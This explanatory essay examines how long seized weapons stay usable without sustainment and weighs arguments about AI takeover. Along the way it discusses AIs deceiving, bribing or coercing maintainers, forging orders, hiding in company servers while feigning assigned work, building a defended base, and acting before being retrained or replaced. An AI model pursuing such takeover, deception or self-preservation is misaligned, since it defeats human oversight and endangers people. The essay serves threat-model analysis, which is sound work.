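# How Long Seized Weapons Stay Usable Without Fuel, Maintenance and Munitions

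## What weapon systems need to keep working

Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI sometimes consider a case in which an AI system, pursuing aims its developers did not intend, takes control of a state's drones, aircraft or missiles. Some writers argue that the AI could not use them for long, because weapons need fuel, ammunition and replacement parts, which people supply. On this view, an AI that held the weapons without the people who supply them would have only brief leverage (the ability to make others comply by using or threatening to use weapons).

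Sustainment is everything that keeps a weapon usable after delivery, including fuel, ammunition, parts, repair, software and trained people. It usually costs more than the weapon itself. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for the US Congress, reported in *Weapon System Sustainment* (2022) that operating and support costs have historically averaged about 70 percent of an aircraft's lifetime cost.

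The sustainment a weapon needs to stay usable can be split into six inputs: fuel or electricity, ammunition, spare parts, skilled labour, data links and positioning, and software support. A data link is the radio, satellite or cable connection that carries orders to a weapon and sensor data back from it. Positioning means the signals, usually from GPS satellites, that a weapon uses to calculate its location.

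### One drone through one sortie

The MQ-9 Reaper is a propeller-driven armed drone with a 66-foot wingspan, made by the American company General Atomics. It can fly for more than 24 hours, and the crew that controls it for most of the mission may be on another continent. Because nobody is on board, it seems to need fewer people than other weapons.

A combat air patrol (CAP) keeps one aircraft over an area around the clock. Senior Airman Christian Clausen, a public-affairs writer with the Air Force wing at Creech in Nevada, described the work behind a patrol by the Reaper, a remotely piloted aircraft (RPA), in a series of three articles. *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial combat air patrol capabilities* covers planning, and two articles titled *Piecing the puzzle together, RPAs provide crucial CAP capabilities* cover maintenance and the flight itself. The series dates from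 when the Air Force still flew the older MQ-1 Predator as well. Clausen wrote that these aircraft "don't fly themselves as autonomous super machines" and that more than 30 Air Force career fields contributed to each patrol.

Work on a Reaper patrol starts well before takeoff. A joint commander orders the patrol, the order passes down to a squadron's operations director, and intelligence staff brief the crew on the area. Forecasters check the weather, which can affect a Reaper more than a fighter or an airliner.

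Maintainers fuel the aircraft on the flight line. The standard version holds 4,000 pounds of fuel, about 600 gallons, and the extended-range version holds 6,000 pounds, according to the U.S. Air Force's fact sheet *MQ-9 Reaper* (2025). Arming the aircraft takes more people. Clausen described airmen from more than seven ammunition sections who draw the weapons from storage, build the bombs, account for every piece and deliver them to the aircraft, where a load crew of three attaches them by checklist. A separate shop maintains the generators, nitrogen carts, stands and bomb lifts that the other shops use, and nobody can service the aircraft without this equipment.

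An avionics specialist then tests the electronics and loads codes for GPS, encryption and the system friendly forces use to recognise the aircraft. The crew chief, the mechanic in charge of the aircraft, checks the antennas, landing gear, brakes, wings and engine and looks for leaks. Communications maintainers inspect the ground control station, which serves as the Reaper's cockpit, and its antennas, relays and satellite connection.

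Under the older method, a local crew near the runway flies the Reaper's takeoff by line-of-sight radio, because the delay on a satellite link makes manual takeoff and landing impractical. Clausen explained that once the aircraft has climbed, the local crew powers up the aircraft's satellite terminal and hands control to a pilot and a sensor operator in the United States. A mission intelligence coordinator works beside them, and a group of imagery analysts elsewhere watches the video. People in all these jobs work in shifts during the patrol. Afterwards, the remote crew flies the Reaper back towards its base and the local crew lands it.

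After the flight, mechanics inspect the aircraft and make any repairs it needs. If they find structural damage, they take it out of service and replace it with another, as long as a spare is available. Mechanics also have work beyond this routine. King's *Crew chiefs complete inspection on MQ-9 Reapers* describes a one-time inspection in which crew chiefs lifted each aircraft in a deployed squadron and removed the suspect parts so that specialists could test them for hidden flaws. The inspection took four to six hours per aircraft.

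Each drone patrol takes nearly 200 airmen, according to the caption that the U.S. Air Force ran with Clausen's series. Public-affairs writers have an obvious motive to make every job sound essential, so a breakdown by job is more useful. The Guardian's graphic *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists 14 pilots and 14 sensor operators for one 24-hour patrol with four aircraft, and its maintenance entries total 77.

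That total covers the ground stations and intelligence networks as well as the aircraft. The number can be smaller at a single airfield. At Kandahar in Afghanistan, 78 airmen and a handful of General Atomics contractors maintained about 20 Reapers in 12-hour shifts, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Expeditionary AMU keeps Reapers prowling the skies over Afghanistan*. That is roughly four maintainers per aircraft. Those Reapers had come almost straight from the factory, so an older fleet would probably need more.

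Since then the Air Force has automated part of the sortie. Munguia (2023), in *SLR*, described a change that lets the remote crew start, taxi, launch and land a Reaper by satellite, with an autopilot flying the takeoff and landing. The aircraft no longer needs local pilots or their ground station, but it still needs mechanics to start it from a portable control unit, transfer control to the remote crew, and refuel and rearm it between flights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Off-Road Reaper* put the reduction at about 55 people, and some exercises used only ten airmen and a pallet and a half of equipment. The ten-person figure comes from exercises, and a team that size can turn an aircraft around but not overhaul it. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported the same division of labour in a later combat operation, with a remote crew handling the aircraft by satellite and people on the ground refuelling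 it before it took off again.

Spare parts and software support come from outside the base, so the need for them is harder to see in a single sortie. General Atomics no longer makes the MQ-9A, the model the U.S. Air Force flies, according to 45eNord.ca's *L'USAF se démène pour acheter les quelques faucheurs MQ-9 qu'elle peut trouver* (2026), and the service's aircraft storage depot has none in stock. The Air Force has instead reused parts from retired Predators. The service's *MQ-9 Agile Combat Employment* tied landings at unfamiliar airfields to both the Reaper's next software upgrade and the portable control unit. An owner cut off from the manufacturer would keep the software already on the aircraft but get no later fixes.

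### Repair, and how to measure it

The US military divides maintenance into two levels. Field maintenance is the frequent, simpler work that a unit does itself, like most of what the Reaper's mechanics do between flights. Depot maintenance is major overhaul at a specialized plant, which GAO defines as requiring extensive industrial facilities, specialized tools or people with experience that other maintenance units lack. A captured air base would have the means for field maintenance, at least at first, but would seldom include a depot.

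When parts run short, mechanics turn to cannibalization, taking working parts from one machine to repair another. The reuse of Predator parts is a mild case, since the donor aircraft had already retired. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), on ground vehicles, describes a similar case in which the US Army cut back its depot overhauls and made up part of the loss by harvesting parts from vehicles it was phasing out. For an owner with no suppliers, cannibalization is the main way to keep machines running, but each machine stripped for parts leaves the fleet smaller.

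The usual measure of an aircraft fleet's condition is its mission-capable rate, the share of time that its aircraft can fly at least one of their assigned missions. The F-22 fighter, for example, has two air-to-air missions and one air-to-ground mission, and it counts as mission capable if it can fly any one of them. The stricter "full" rate requires all assigned missions and can be much lower. For the F-35 fighter, the two rates were 44 and 25 percent in fiscal year 2025, according to GAO figures reported by the aviation news site AVweb. The looser rate is probably the relevant one here, because someone who had seized a fleet might need only one mission from it. The military achieves these rates with its suppliers, depots and contractors all at work.

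### What use consumes and what time takes away

Some inputs are used up only when the weapon is used. A parked Reaper drone burns no fuel, fires no missiles and puts no flying wear on its engine and brakes. An owner can stretch these inputs by flying less, and they can last a good while for a force that threatens more than it fights. A hard campaign uses them up quickly. Ynet's *25% of US Reaper drone fleet lost in war with Iran* (2026) reported growing concern among Pentagon officials that the fighting was consuming drones, cruise missiles and air-defence interceptors faster than industry could replace them.

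Other inputs degrade or expire even when nobody flies. The standard example is shelf life, which is how long a stored munition or battery stays reliable. Propellants and explosives age chemically, seals harden, and batteries lose their charge. Airframes also deteriorate. A structural mechanic Clausen interviewed listed moisture absorption, along with wear and tear, among the causes of flaws that can leave a Reaper unfit to fly. Codes for encrypted links expire on a schedule, after which even a working radio may be useless to its holder. People also forget skills they do not practise.

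A weapon can also lose its value because the opponent has changed. In *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, the Congressional Budget Office put the service life of defences against small drones at about four to five years, with repairs and upgrades throughout, and expected them to need replacing especially if the drones kept evolving.

Saving the weapons for later conserves fuel and missiles, but the codes still expire, the batteries run down and skills fade. How long even one aircraft would last therefore depends on how much the owner means to use it, and any estimate has to state the intended use.

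### Command and possession

So far, "owner" has meant whoever holds the weapon. But an AI could take over a force in two ways. Seizure of command means taking control of a weapon's orders or software while its crews, bases and suppliers may still be working. Seizure of possession means holding the hardware after its former owner's support has gone.

The Reaper's missions come from an air operations centre, the headquarters that decides where each aircraft goes and what it does there. If an AI controlled the messages leaving that centre and nobody doubted the orders, the munitions airmen would still build the bombs, the load crew would attach them and the crew chief would sign off the aircraft. All six inputs would keep arriving until people noticed and stopped work. Maintenance records can't show how long that would take.

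If the AI had the same Reapers on an abandoned base, it would have only the fuel in their tanks and the weapons already on their wings. After one flight, nobody would be there to refuel them.

An intruder who captured only the data link of a Reaper in flight would control only that aircraft, and only until its fuel ran out, which from full tanks takes a little over a day. The link is also a weak point. Weiss (2026), in *US loses at least 45 reaper drones, 25% of fleet*, cited an official who said that some of the Reapers lost in the Iran war crashed after their operators lost communications with them.

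How much an AI could command therefore depends on which system it got into. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, sorted military AI by the job it does, including supporting decisions, controlling weapons, and running logistics. Software that steers a munition over its last mile controls only that munition. Software that recommends targets or plans supply controls no weapon directly, but it shapes the work of the thousands of people who keep the weapons working. In terms of sustainment, access to this second kind of software looks far more durable.

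Command of weapons can turn into mere possession of them. Once people discover that their orders come from an AI, mechanics can walk away and suppliers can stop shipping. The sceptical argument applies from then on but is weak before, and that point might come late if the AI could pay, deceive or coerce enough people into staying.

A force can also lose its support while its command stays in place. The Afghan Air Force had its own commanders and pilots in 2021, but it relied almost wholly on contractors, most of them American, to maintain its aircraft, and they left in May and June. *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?*, by Cunningham and Windrem, quotes a former senior Afghan officer who said that every aircraft with battle damage or in need of maintenance stayed on the ground, and that "in a matter of months" 60 percent of the Black Hawk helicopters were grounded this way. Cunningham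 and Windrem, who worked for the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, concluded that an air force without constant support will fall apart in weeks, whereas soldiers on foot may find more weapons and ammunition on the battlefield. The officer's figure is slightly less severe than their conclusion, since it does not include the other 40 percent of the helicopters.

### Six classes of weapon

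Some weapons need far less care between uses than a Reaper and others need much more, so the evidence makes sense only when each class of weapon is considered separately.

| Class | Examples | Energy | Who operates it | After one use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small battery drones | Quadcopters, hand-launched drones | Rechargeable battery | Remote pilot or onboard software | Recharge, or lost on the target |
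| Long-endurance drones | MQ-9 Reaper | Aviation fuel | Remote crew | Refuel, rearm, inspect |
| Combat aircraft | F-35, F-22, armed helicopters | Aviation fuel | Crew on board | Refuel, rearm, inspect |
| Ground vehicles | Abrams tank, supply trucks | Diesel or jet fuel | Crew on board | Refuel, rearm, repair |
| Uncrewed vessels | Surface and underwater drones | Fuel or battery | Remote crew or onboard software | Refuel or recharge, or lost on the target |
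| Stored missiles | Hellfire, cruise missiles, interceptors | Propellant or fuel carried inside | Launch crew | Nothing left to maintain |

The column on operators matters because most combat aircraft and ground vehicles in service cannot move without a person inside. An AI could use them only through people who obeyed it, or after somebody had rebuilt them. Drones and uncrewed vessels don't need anyone aboard, but they too have human operators today. For instance, GAO's *Military Personnel* (2018) noted that the US Navy and Marine Corps chose to have military personnel operate their uncrewed aircraft and vessels.

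Stored missiles differ from other weapon systems because each one flies only once and needs no maintenance afterwards. Before launch, most of what can go wrong involves the missile's shelf life, its launcher, or the codes and targeting data it needs. Its holder can also threaten to use it for years without using anything up, whereas an aircraft has to fly to be a convincing threat.

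## The argument that seized weapons would not last, and the replies

Sceptics say that an AI which seized weapons would soon find them useless. Their argument joins a point about machinery to predictions about how people would behave and what the AI would want. It runs:

1. An AI gains leverage from weapons only while it can use them, or while others believe it can.
2. Weapons become unusable some time after their sustainment stops. (Empirical)
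3. Sustainment depends on people, and the AI could not replace those people with machines in time. (Empirical)
4. People would stop sustaining the weapons soon after an AI seized them. (Empirical)
5. The weapons would then fail before the AI had achieved what it seized them for. (Empirical, but the answer varies with the AI's purpose)

Therefore the AI's leverage would be brief, and it could not turn the weapons into lasting control.

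The first premise follows from what leverage means, and hardly anyone disputes the second. The disagreement is about the other premises, and mostly about how long things take. Let S be how long people keep supporting the weapons after the seizure, U how long the weapons stay usable once that support ends, N how long the AI needs to achieve its purpose, and R how long it needs to build machines that can do the maintainers' work. The weapons last for S + U, and the argument succeeds only if S + U is shorter than both N and R. If S + U is longer than N, the AI achieves its purpose before the weapons fail, and if it is longer than R, the AI can take over the maintenance and the weapons need not fail at all.

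The Afghan Air Force lost its contractors in 2021, and both S and U were short. But an AI might be able to keep its maintainers much longer than the Afghan government did. It might also need only a few working aircraft, in which case a fleet that had lost more than half its helicopters could still be enough.

### Whether machines fail without people

Some sceptics extend the argument beyond weapons. They hold that much of the estimated risk from AI depends on the assumption, usually unstated, that a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) would find logistics trivial. Wars depend on long supply lines. If supply were as hard for an AI as it is for an army, a takeover would take more resources and time, and people would have more chances to stop it. These sceptics think the AI's own hardware has the same weakness as the weapons. They expect the power grid to collapse within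 days of losing its workers, and robots and computers to stop working within weeks or months.

Other writers on AI risk reply with a thought experiment. In it, every human dies at once, leaving behind one AI with the ability of a great scientist, running on a single chip attached to a solar panel, and two robots it can steer remotely. The robots search nearby buildings for more chips and panels, and each working pair runs another copy of the AI. The robots also build more robots from salvaged parts and repair each other. No part of this setup would obviously fail within months. Solar panels are designed to last about 25 to 30 years, and a chip kept cool and clean can probably work for decades.

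The panels don't depend on the grid, so its collapse makes no difference in this case. A sceptic who accepts that the AI has the panels has to give up the claim about weeks or months, at least for the computers, but can still argue that rebuilding an industrial economy from there would be very slow.

That seems right, though nobody can quantify it well. Each robot built from old car parts would be cruder than the one that built it, so the process might stall before it produced anything precise. With only two robots, one accident could end the process, whereas a robot factory's stock would leave more room for mistakes. New chips are the hardest part to make because they require ultra-pure materials and extremely precise machines. But companies built today's chip industry to make chips cheaply, and an AI with decades' worth of salvaged chips could use simpler, slower methods that no company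 would pay for.

But the thought experiment is about whether an AI could survive, and the AI could well keep running on scavenged equipment for decades after most of its captured aircraft had stopped flying. A solar panel can recharge a quadcopter, but it can't supply a Reaper with aviation fuel or make its missiles. Weapons are also harder to salvage than computers, because homes and offices are full of chips, while even the U.S. Air Force struggles to find spare Reapers.

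The thought experiment also removes every opponent, so the robots have unlimited time. With hostile people nearby, the AI would have to guard its robots and panels while its weapons were wearing out. A robot factory large enough to matter would be hard to hide, and opponents who found it could bomb it before it was finished.

Some takeover scenarios avoid the supply problem with nanotechnology: microscopic machines that could build copies of themselves, and then other things, out of local materials. A force with such machines would need no supply lines. Nobody has built them, and experts dispute whether anyone could. Many people who doubt takeover scenarios on logistical grounds grant that the machines are possible, but argue that developing them would take a year or more of physical experiments, which an AI could not skip by thinking faster. If so, nanotechnology would not help an AI that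 had just captured an air base.

The same dependence on people has led some writers to call it self-defeating for an AI to kill its maintainers. Without them the electricity would fail, and the AI would shut down along with its weapons. To survive, it would first need something like a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and at least a few dozen robots with human-level skills. (An AI might also cause mass deaths without using captured weapons at all, but it would face the same problem afterwards.)

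This reasoning has some exceptions. An AI with a badly specified goal might not care whether it survived. One that did care could store energy or secure its own power plant beforehand. And an AI that needs its maintainers has a strong motive to keep them alive and working, which undermines the premise that their support would soon stop.

### Keeping people at work

That premise looks like the weakest part of the sceptical argument. An AI could hire, bribe, trick or threaten maintainers, and many of them might never learn whom they were working for. The airmen who build a Reaper's bombs act on orders much as a police officer who sees an arrest warrant on a screen makes the arrest without asking who entered it. Technicians have also knowingly worked for new owners, as some did on Iran's American aircraft after the 1979 revolution.

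Human dictators don't maintain their own weapons. Stalin rose through a post in the Communist Party and took over a country whose railways, factories and army already had staff. An AI that rose this way would also inherit the people who supply and maintain the weapons. But Stalin spent years making and breaking alliances, and the longer an AI did the same, the greater the risk that somebody would notice.

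Even discovery might not end the support at once. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, considered why people might fail to switch off a dangerous AI even when they can. They have to detect the problem, understand it, decide what to do and act, although some of these steps can overlap. If finance, medicine or freight depends on the same system, the people in charge may still have the legal right to stop it but no workable way to do without it. They can make a shutdown less disruptive by keeping independent backup systems and staff who know how to work without the AI.

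The same could happen with a military supply system. If an AI managed deliveries for a whole air force and misused them at one base, shutting it down would also cut off the loyal bases. Commanders might therefore hesitate for days or weeks, while the base under the AI's control kept receiving fuel.

But threats are a poor way to get skilled work that is hard to check, because a frightened mechanic can leave a fault that shows up only in flight. A Reaper patrol depends on many trades, and a refusal in one of the important ones could ground the aircraft. Money and deception are less likely to provoke sabotage, but deception stops working once people learn the truth, and money works only while the AI can pay and people are willing to take it.

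Support could therefore end within hours if the seizure was obvious, or continue for years if nobody noticed it.

### A base of its own

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argued in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could build up their own support without any superhuman abilities. He first estimated how many AIs there might be, assuming that training the first human-level AI would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations and running one copy would take about 10^14 per second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10^30 / 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces.

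Each copy could do whatever a person can do remotely from a computer. On a drone patrol, copies could do the work of the pilots, sensor operators and imagery analysts, but not most of the maintenance jobs, which must be done by hand. More generally, Sienicki and Sienicki distinguished an AI's cognitive ability from its resources, in which they included infrastructure and help from people. More copies would add cognitive ability but would not directly supply those resources.

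Karnofsky recognised that AIs without property of their own would be vulnerable, since people could attack or shut down the sites holding most of their servers. He therefore argued that they would need an "AI headquarters" where they could safely run servers and factories and build robots and drones. They could recruit people to rent or buy the property, so the authorities would see only its legal owner. They could also hide inside a company's servers while appearing to do their assigned work. If they already operated many drones and other weapons, he thought it could be "pretty straightforward" to defend some territory, or they could make a deal with a government for its help.

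In this plan, seized weapons would only have to deter an attack while the headquarters grew. Karnofsky compared this with the position of many small countries, which others hesitate to attack. Meanwhile, human allies could buy fuel and parts on the open market, and the factories could work towards producing machines that do the maintenance themselves.

Karnofsky described these scenarios as "necessarily speculative". The headquarters would still need supplies and maintenance. If it bought its supplies, it would depend on the sellers, and governments that recognised the danger could cut it off as they do with countries under sanctions. He expected the full scale of the threat to stay ambiguous, which would delay such a response. His main scenario also begins in a world where companies already use huge numbers of AIs. If people had allowed only a few AIs, he thought a single AI might start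 with hacked servers and a handful of human allies. At first it would have no drones to defend it, so it would have to rely on secrecy.

The sceptical argument is therefore much weaker against an AI that prepares for a long time before seizing weapons than against one that seizes them first and looks for supplies afterwards. The preparation could fail, but by the time the AI openly seizes weapons, it might already have closed much of the gap between how long they would last and how long it needs them.

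### How long control has to last

Whether seized weapons would fail too soon depends on the aim, because different aims take different amounts of time. The table gives rough figures for four aims.

| Purpose | Time needed | What has to stay usable |
|---|---|---|
| Single strike | Minutes to about a day | Weapons that crews have already fuelled and armed |
| Threat | Until the target gives in, perhaps days to years | Enough weapons to be believed |
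| Coup | Hours to several days | A few loyal or deceived units, and communications |
| Lasting rule | Years, with no fixed end | A whole supply system and the people or machines in it |

The argument that seized weapons would not last barely applies to a single strike, because a stored missile or a fuelled and armed Reaper could carry one out without further support. But a strike uses up weapons and gives the AI no control over what people do next. If enough of its opponents survive with their factories and forces, the AI will have revealed itself and will have fewer weapons left to use against them.

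A threat can remain credible after the ability to carry it out is gone. If outsiders can't tell how many of an AI's missiles still work, they may have to assume that most do. Stored missiles are better for such threats than aircraft, which have to fly to be convincing. But each threat the AI carries out leaves it with fewer weapons for the next, and a government that keeps count could become harder to frighten.

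#### The evidence from coups

A coup is a useful comparison because a small group tries to turn a brief hold on weapons into control of a country. The plotters need their weapons only until most officers and officials accept them as the new government. In his book *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh studied how this happens. He compiled a database of known coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers who had joined or opposed coups in Ghana.

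Singh argued against two common explanations of coup outcomes. One treats a coup as a battle, which the stronger side wins, and the other treats it as a kind of election, which goes to the side with more support. According to Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, most of the officers Singh interviewed said their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They backed the side that seemed more likely to win.

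Singh called this a coordination game, a situation in which people want to do what others do and so have to guess what that will be. Good Authority's *anyone planning a coup should read this first* explains that on this theory a coup succeeds when its leaders convince others that it will.

A simplified version of the officer's choice shows why. Suppose he gains *g* if he backs the winning side and loses *l* if he backs the losing side, whichever side that is. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, joining it is worth *pg* − (1 − *p*)*l*, and opposing it is worth (1 − *p*)*g* − *pl*. Joining is better whenever *p* is above one half. The number of tanks on each side matters only if it changes his estimate of *p*.

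This helps explain why plotters hurry to capture radio and television stations and seldom need to fight much. In *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, her review of Singh's book for The Strategy Bridge, Beth Rabinowitz noted that plotters generally win with little force and few casualties. Officers told Singh they were unwilling to sacrifice their soldiers for a lost cause. Such attempts would use little fuel or ammunition, so the stocks already at a barracks would probably be enough.

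Individual cases suggest that armies choose sides quickly. On 20 July 1944, German officers who had tried to kill Hitler assured their colleagues that the whole army was with them. But they failed to capture the radio stations, and in the late afternoon the propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, announced on air that Hitler was alive. Even those who had supported the plot then began to desert it.

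The February 1936 coup attempt in Tokyo lasted longer. Junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers assassinated political and military leaders and occupied large parts of the city centre. Some undecided officers seemed ready to join them on the first day. But the emperor ordered the army to put the coup down, and on the third and fourth days the army as a whole turned against the rebels. Orbach attributed the delay to senior generals who wanted to avoid a battle in central Tokyo.

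Both attempts failed, so they are better evidence of how fast a coup can collapse than of how quickly one can succeed. A coup did succeed in Ghana on 4 June 1979, when young officers led by Jerry Rawlings overthrew the military government. After a successful coup, the army's mechanics and suppliers usually keep their jobs and immediately start working for the new rulers. The plotters' own weapons have to last only a short time, because once they succeed they have the rest of the army's weapons too.

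An AI might get the same benefit, but more weapons would not guarantee it. During the failed Soviet coup of 1991, the plotters had far more military power than the resistance led by Boris Yeltsin. Yeltsin's side persuaded the public and the army that the plotters were losing their troops. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament. An AI with a large captured arsenal could lose in the same way if the people it still depended on expected it to lose.

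Singh's findings may also not carry over to an AI. Seven of his eight detailed case studies are from Ghana, and Orbach questioned whether they describe coups in general. Orbach also thought Singh had underrated ideology. In Germany, both sides assumed that soldiers would not follow the plotters while Hitler lived, and in Japan few officers would defy the emperor. A coup led openly by an AI could face a similar barrier. If every officer assumed that no colleague would serve a machine, each would expect the coup to fail, however many drones the AI had.

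An AI that acted through a human general or president might avoid this problem. Singh found that coups led by senior generals were more likely to succeed than those led by junior officers, partly because generals have more influence over what others hear and believe. Orders forged in the name of a general or president could have some of the same effect for as long as people trusted them.

But control of information is hard to achieve and does not always work. During Turkey's attempted coup in 2016, rebels occupied a major television station, but President Erdoğan still addressed the country through an aide's iPhone, and angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. In Ghana in 1967, The Strategy Bridge recounts, loyal mid-ranking officers arrested the plotters even though the plotters controlled the messages officers received.

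Human coup plotters also limit their use of force because they want to govern the country afterwards and because their opponents are fellow citizens. An AI and the people resisting it might not show the same restraint. Their conflict could become a war, which would use up weapons much faster than a coup would.

#### Lasting rule

The sceptical argument is strongest against lasting rule, because no stock of captured weapons can last indefinitely. The AI must therefore either keep people working for it or replace them with machines. Ajeya Cotra and others have tried to estimate when machines could replace people, but the date is uncertain.

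An AI that had to rule by constant violence would find both options harder. Enough destruction to break organised resistance would probably also disrupt the trade, power supply and factories the AI needed. It would do better to take over a working country with little fighting, which would require a great many people to cooperate.

### Waiting, dispersing and rebuilding

Sceptics can also point out that defenders can cut off a seized force's supplies, stay out of its reach where possible, and wait for its aircraft to break down, rather than defeat it in battle. They can also disperse their own people and equipment so that no single strike destroys too much, and build new weapons while the AI uses up its old ones. Sienicki and Sienicki made a related point about human extinction. Because people live in many places and circumstances, anyone predicting that all of them would die has to explain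 why survival and adaptation would fail everywhere.

Simple arithmetic shows how much the defenders gain by starting with more industry. Suppose that an AI's base begins with one hundredth of its opponents' industrial resources and doubles them every two years, while the opponents double theirs every four years. The base catches up after *t* years, when 2^(*t*/2) = 100 × 2^(*t*/4), so *t* is about 27. The captured weapons would have to protect the base for all that time. If the base could double its resources every month instead, it would catch up in about seven months, and a stock of missiles in good condition might last that long. The growth rates are invented, but they show why people who expect AI to automate industry very quickly find the sceptical argument less convincing.

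Waiting also has risks. A government whose cities were threatened might give in before the weapons failed, particularly if it did not know when they would fail. The defenders' own armies might rely on AI systems that they no longer trusted. The AI might also use the time to recruit allies or build factories.

Delay could be valuable even if it did not prevent a takeover by itself. Researchers in AI control, who study how to use AI systems safely even if those systems have hostile aims, could do more with years of warning than with weeks. An AI that expected to lose its supplies and freedom if an attempt failed would also have a reason not to try. That reason would be weaker if the AI expected its developers to retrain or replace it soon, because it might not get a better chance later.

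## Maintenance records and what they imply for an unsupported fleet

The sceptical argument depends heavily on U, the time that weapons stay usable after people stop supporting them. Air forces don't publish that figure, since none of them plans to stop maintaining its aircraft. They do publish how often aircraft are unfit to fly while mechanics, depots and manufacturers support them. A poor record with full support doesn't prove that a fleet would fail quickly without it, because the record can come from slow repairs rather than frequent faults.

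### How often supported aircraft are unfit to fly

GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) gives mission-capable rates for each version of the F-35, a recent fighter, up to fiscal year 2025. The latest rates here for the Reaper drone and the F-16, an older fighter, are for fiscal year 2023 and come from figures the Air Force gave Air & Space Forces Magazine. The table also includes the 2024 rate for the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a surveillance drone larger than the Reaper, from the magazine's *Air Force Mission Capability Rates Reach Lowest Levels in Years*.

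| Aircraft | Earlier mission-capable rate | Latest rate |
|---|---|---|
| F-35, all US versions | 67% (2021) | 44% (2025) |
| F-35A, the Air Force version | 71% (2020) | 39% (2025) |
| F-16C | 71% (2022) | 69% (2023) |
| MQ-9A Reaper | 90% (2022) | 86% (2023) |
| RQ-4 Global Hawk | 71% (2022) | 65% (2024) |

Newer figures by type are scarce. According to Defense Daily's *No Word on Whether KC-46 MC Rates Have Improved Since 2024*, the Air Force has declined to give the mission-capable rate for the KC-46, its newest tanker, since 2025.

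Low availability is normal in the US military. Air Force Times' *Air Force aircraft readiness plunges to new low, alarming chief* (2025) reported that the average Air Force aircraft was mission capable 62 percent of the time in fiscal year 2024. The service has historically regarded 75 to 80 percent as acceptable. Everstine's *U.S. Military Services Confront Worsening Aircraft Readiness Rates* reported that only one type of US military aircraft beat its goals in most years from 2015 to 2024, and the Pentagon plans to retire it. GAO found that the services generally miss their availability goals for ships and ground vehicles too.

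A seven-year-old F-35A was available about as often as a 36-year-old F-16, according to a 2025 Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report quoted by the magazine Reason, so age doesn't explain the F-35's record. Stealth aircraft need kinds of maintenance that other aircraft don't. But part of the decline in 2025 had little to do with wear. Air Force officials told GAO that the programme had accepted new aircraft that could not perform their missions because of software delays. They also blamed scarce parts and corrosion.

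The Reaper does much better, probably because it is a simpler machine, with a propeller, no cockpit and no stealth coating to maintain. The lack of an onboard pilot doesn't explain its rate by itself, because the Global Hawk has no onboard pilot either and its record is closer to a fighter's.

### What the rates leave out

An aircraft counts as mission capable if it can perform just one of its missions. In a fleet of F-35s seized for ground attack, some of the mission-capable aircraft might only be able to collect data.

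The F-35 rates also cover only the aircraft that units hold, not those at a depot, so the rate can be high even when few aircraft are usable. Suppose a fleet has 100 aircraft, of which 20 are at a depot and 60 of the other 80 work. Its mission-capable rate is 75 percent, but its owner can use only 60 of the 100 aircraft.

CBO uses a stricter measure, availability, which is the share of the whole fleet (excluding aircraft in long-term storage) that can fly at least one kind of mission. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF Aircraft Availability on Long Downward Trend, CBO Says* explains that the Pentagon's figures are higher partly because the Pentagon counts as ready some aircraft that their units have taken apart for maintenance. For the F-16, CBO's *Projected Composition of the U.S. Military’s Fleet of Fighter Aircraft Through 2040* gives an availability of 54 percent in the 35th year of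 service, well below the mission-capable rate in the table. The two figures cover slightly different groups of F-16s, so the definitions account for only some of the gap.

Aircraft condition varies widely between bases. The Air Force sends spare parts first to aircraft that are deploying, and deployed aircraft typically have much higher mission-capable rates. An AI that seized a forward base would therefore start with aircraft in better condition than the fleet average, and one that seized a training base would probably start with aircraft in worse condition.

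A mission capable rate can even rise because a fleet has lost aircraft. The rate for the F-15C, another older fighter, rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 53 percent in 2024 as the Air Force retired the worst ones. A new owner could raise its rate the same way by abandoning its worst aircraft, but it would have fewer left.

Another common measure is maintenance hours per flight hour, the hours of human work needed for each hour an aircraft flies. It doesn't count the time aircraft spend waiting for repair. A fighter that sits for three months because nobody can supply a part takes up hardly any labour, so a fleet can appear to need little maintenance while much of it is unusable. The measure is still useful for estimating how many mechanics an AI would have to keep. As an illustration, if a fleet needed 10 hours of work per flight hour, 100 aircraft each flying two hours a day would need 2,000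 hours of work a day, or 200 mechanics working ten hours every day.

### Parts, depots and contractors

Lt. Gen. Linda Hurry, who commands the Air Force's supply and depot organisation, said in September 2026 that the share of aircraft grounded for lack of parts had risen 87 percent in seven years. Primary Ignition's *Air Force's $14 Billion Supply Hole Exposes a Fleet on the Edge* (2026) reported her remarks and her estimate that supply was $14 billion short. She was arguing for money, and the 87 percent can't be converted into a number of aircraft without the starting share. She also complained that often only one company makes a critical part, and said she needed five.

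GAO found similar problems in the F-35 programme. The office that manages the aircraft's support told GAO that it had long underestimated the fleet's need for spare parts, and that the military had put buying aircraft ahead of building repair depots. Maintainers also tended to reorder a part only after it ran out. By 2023 more than 10,000 F-35 components were waiting for repair, according to Shephard Media's *GAO report reveals critical F-35 maintenance challenges impacting US fighter readiness*. In June 2026 the head of the programme testified that its logistics system had capacity for 700 to 800 aircraft but was supporting more than 1,300, American and foreign.

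One missing part can ground a fighter even when every other part is in stock. A 2025 study by the F-35's main contractor, which GAO described, found enough supply capacity for 95 percent of the aircraft's parts and a shortfall for about 2 percent, or 48 parts. Some of those 48, including the canopy over the cockpit, are among the parts whose faults most often keep the aircraft from flying.

Spare parts may not be stored at the base that needs them. F-35 operators around the world share a pool of parts, and the Pentagon has no complete record of how many it has bought or where they all are. An AI that controlled the supply system would have to work from the same incomplete records, at least until it persuaded people to count the parts.

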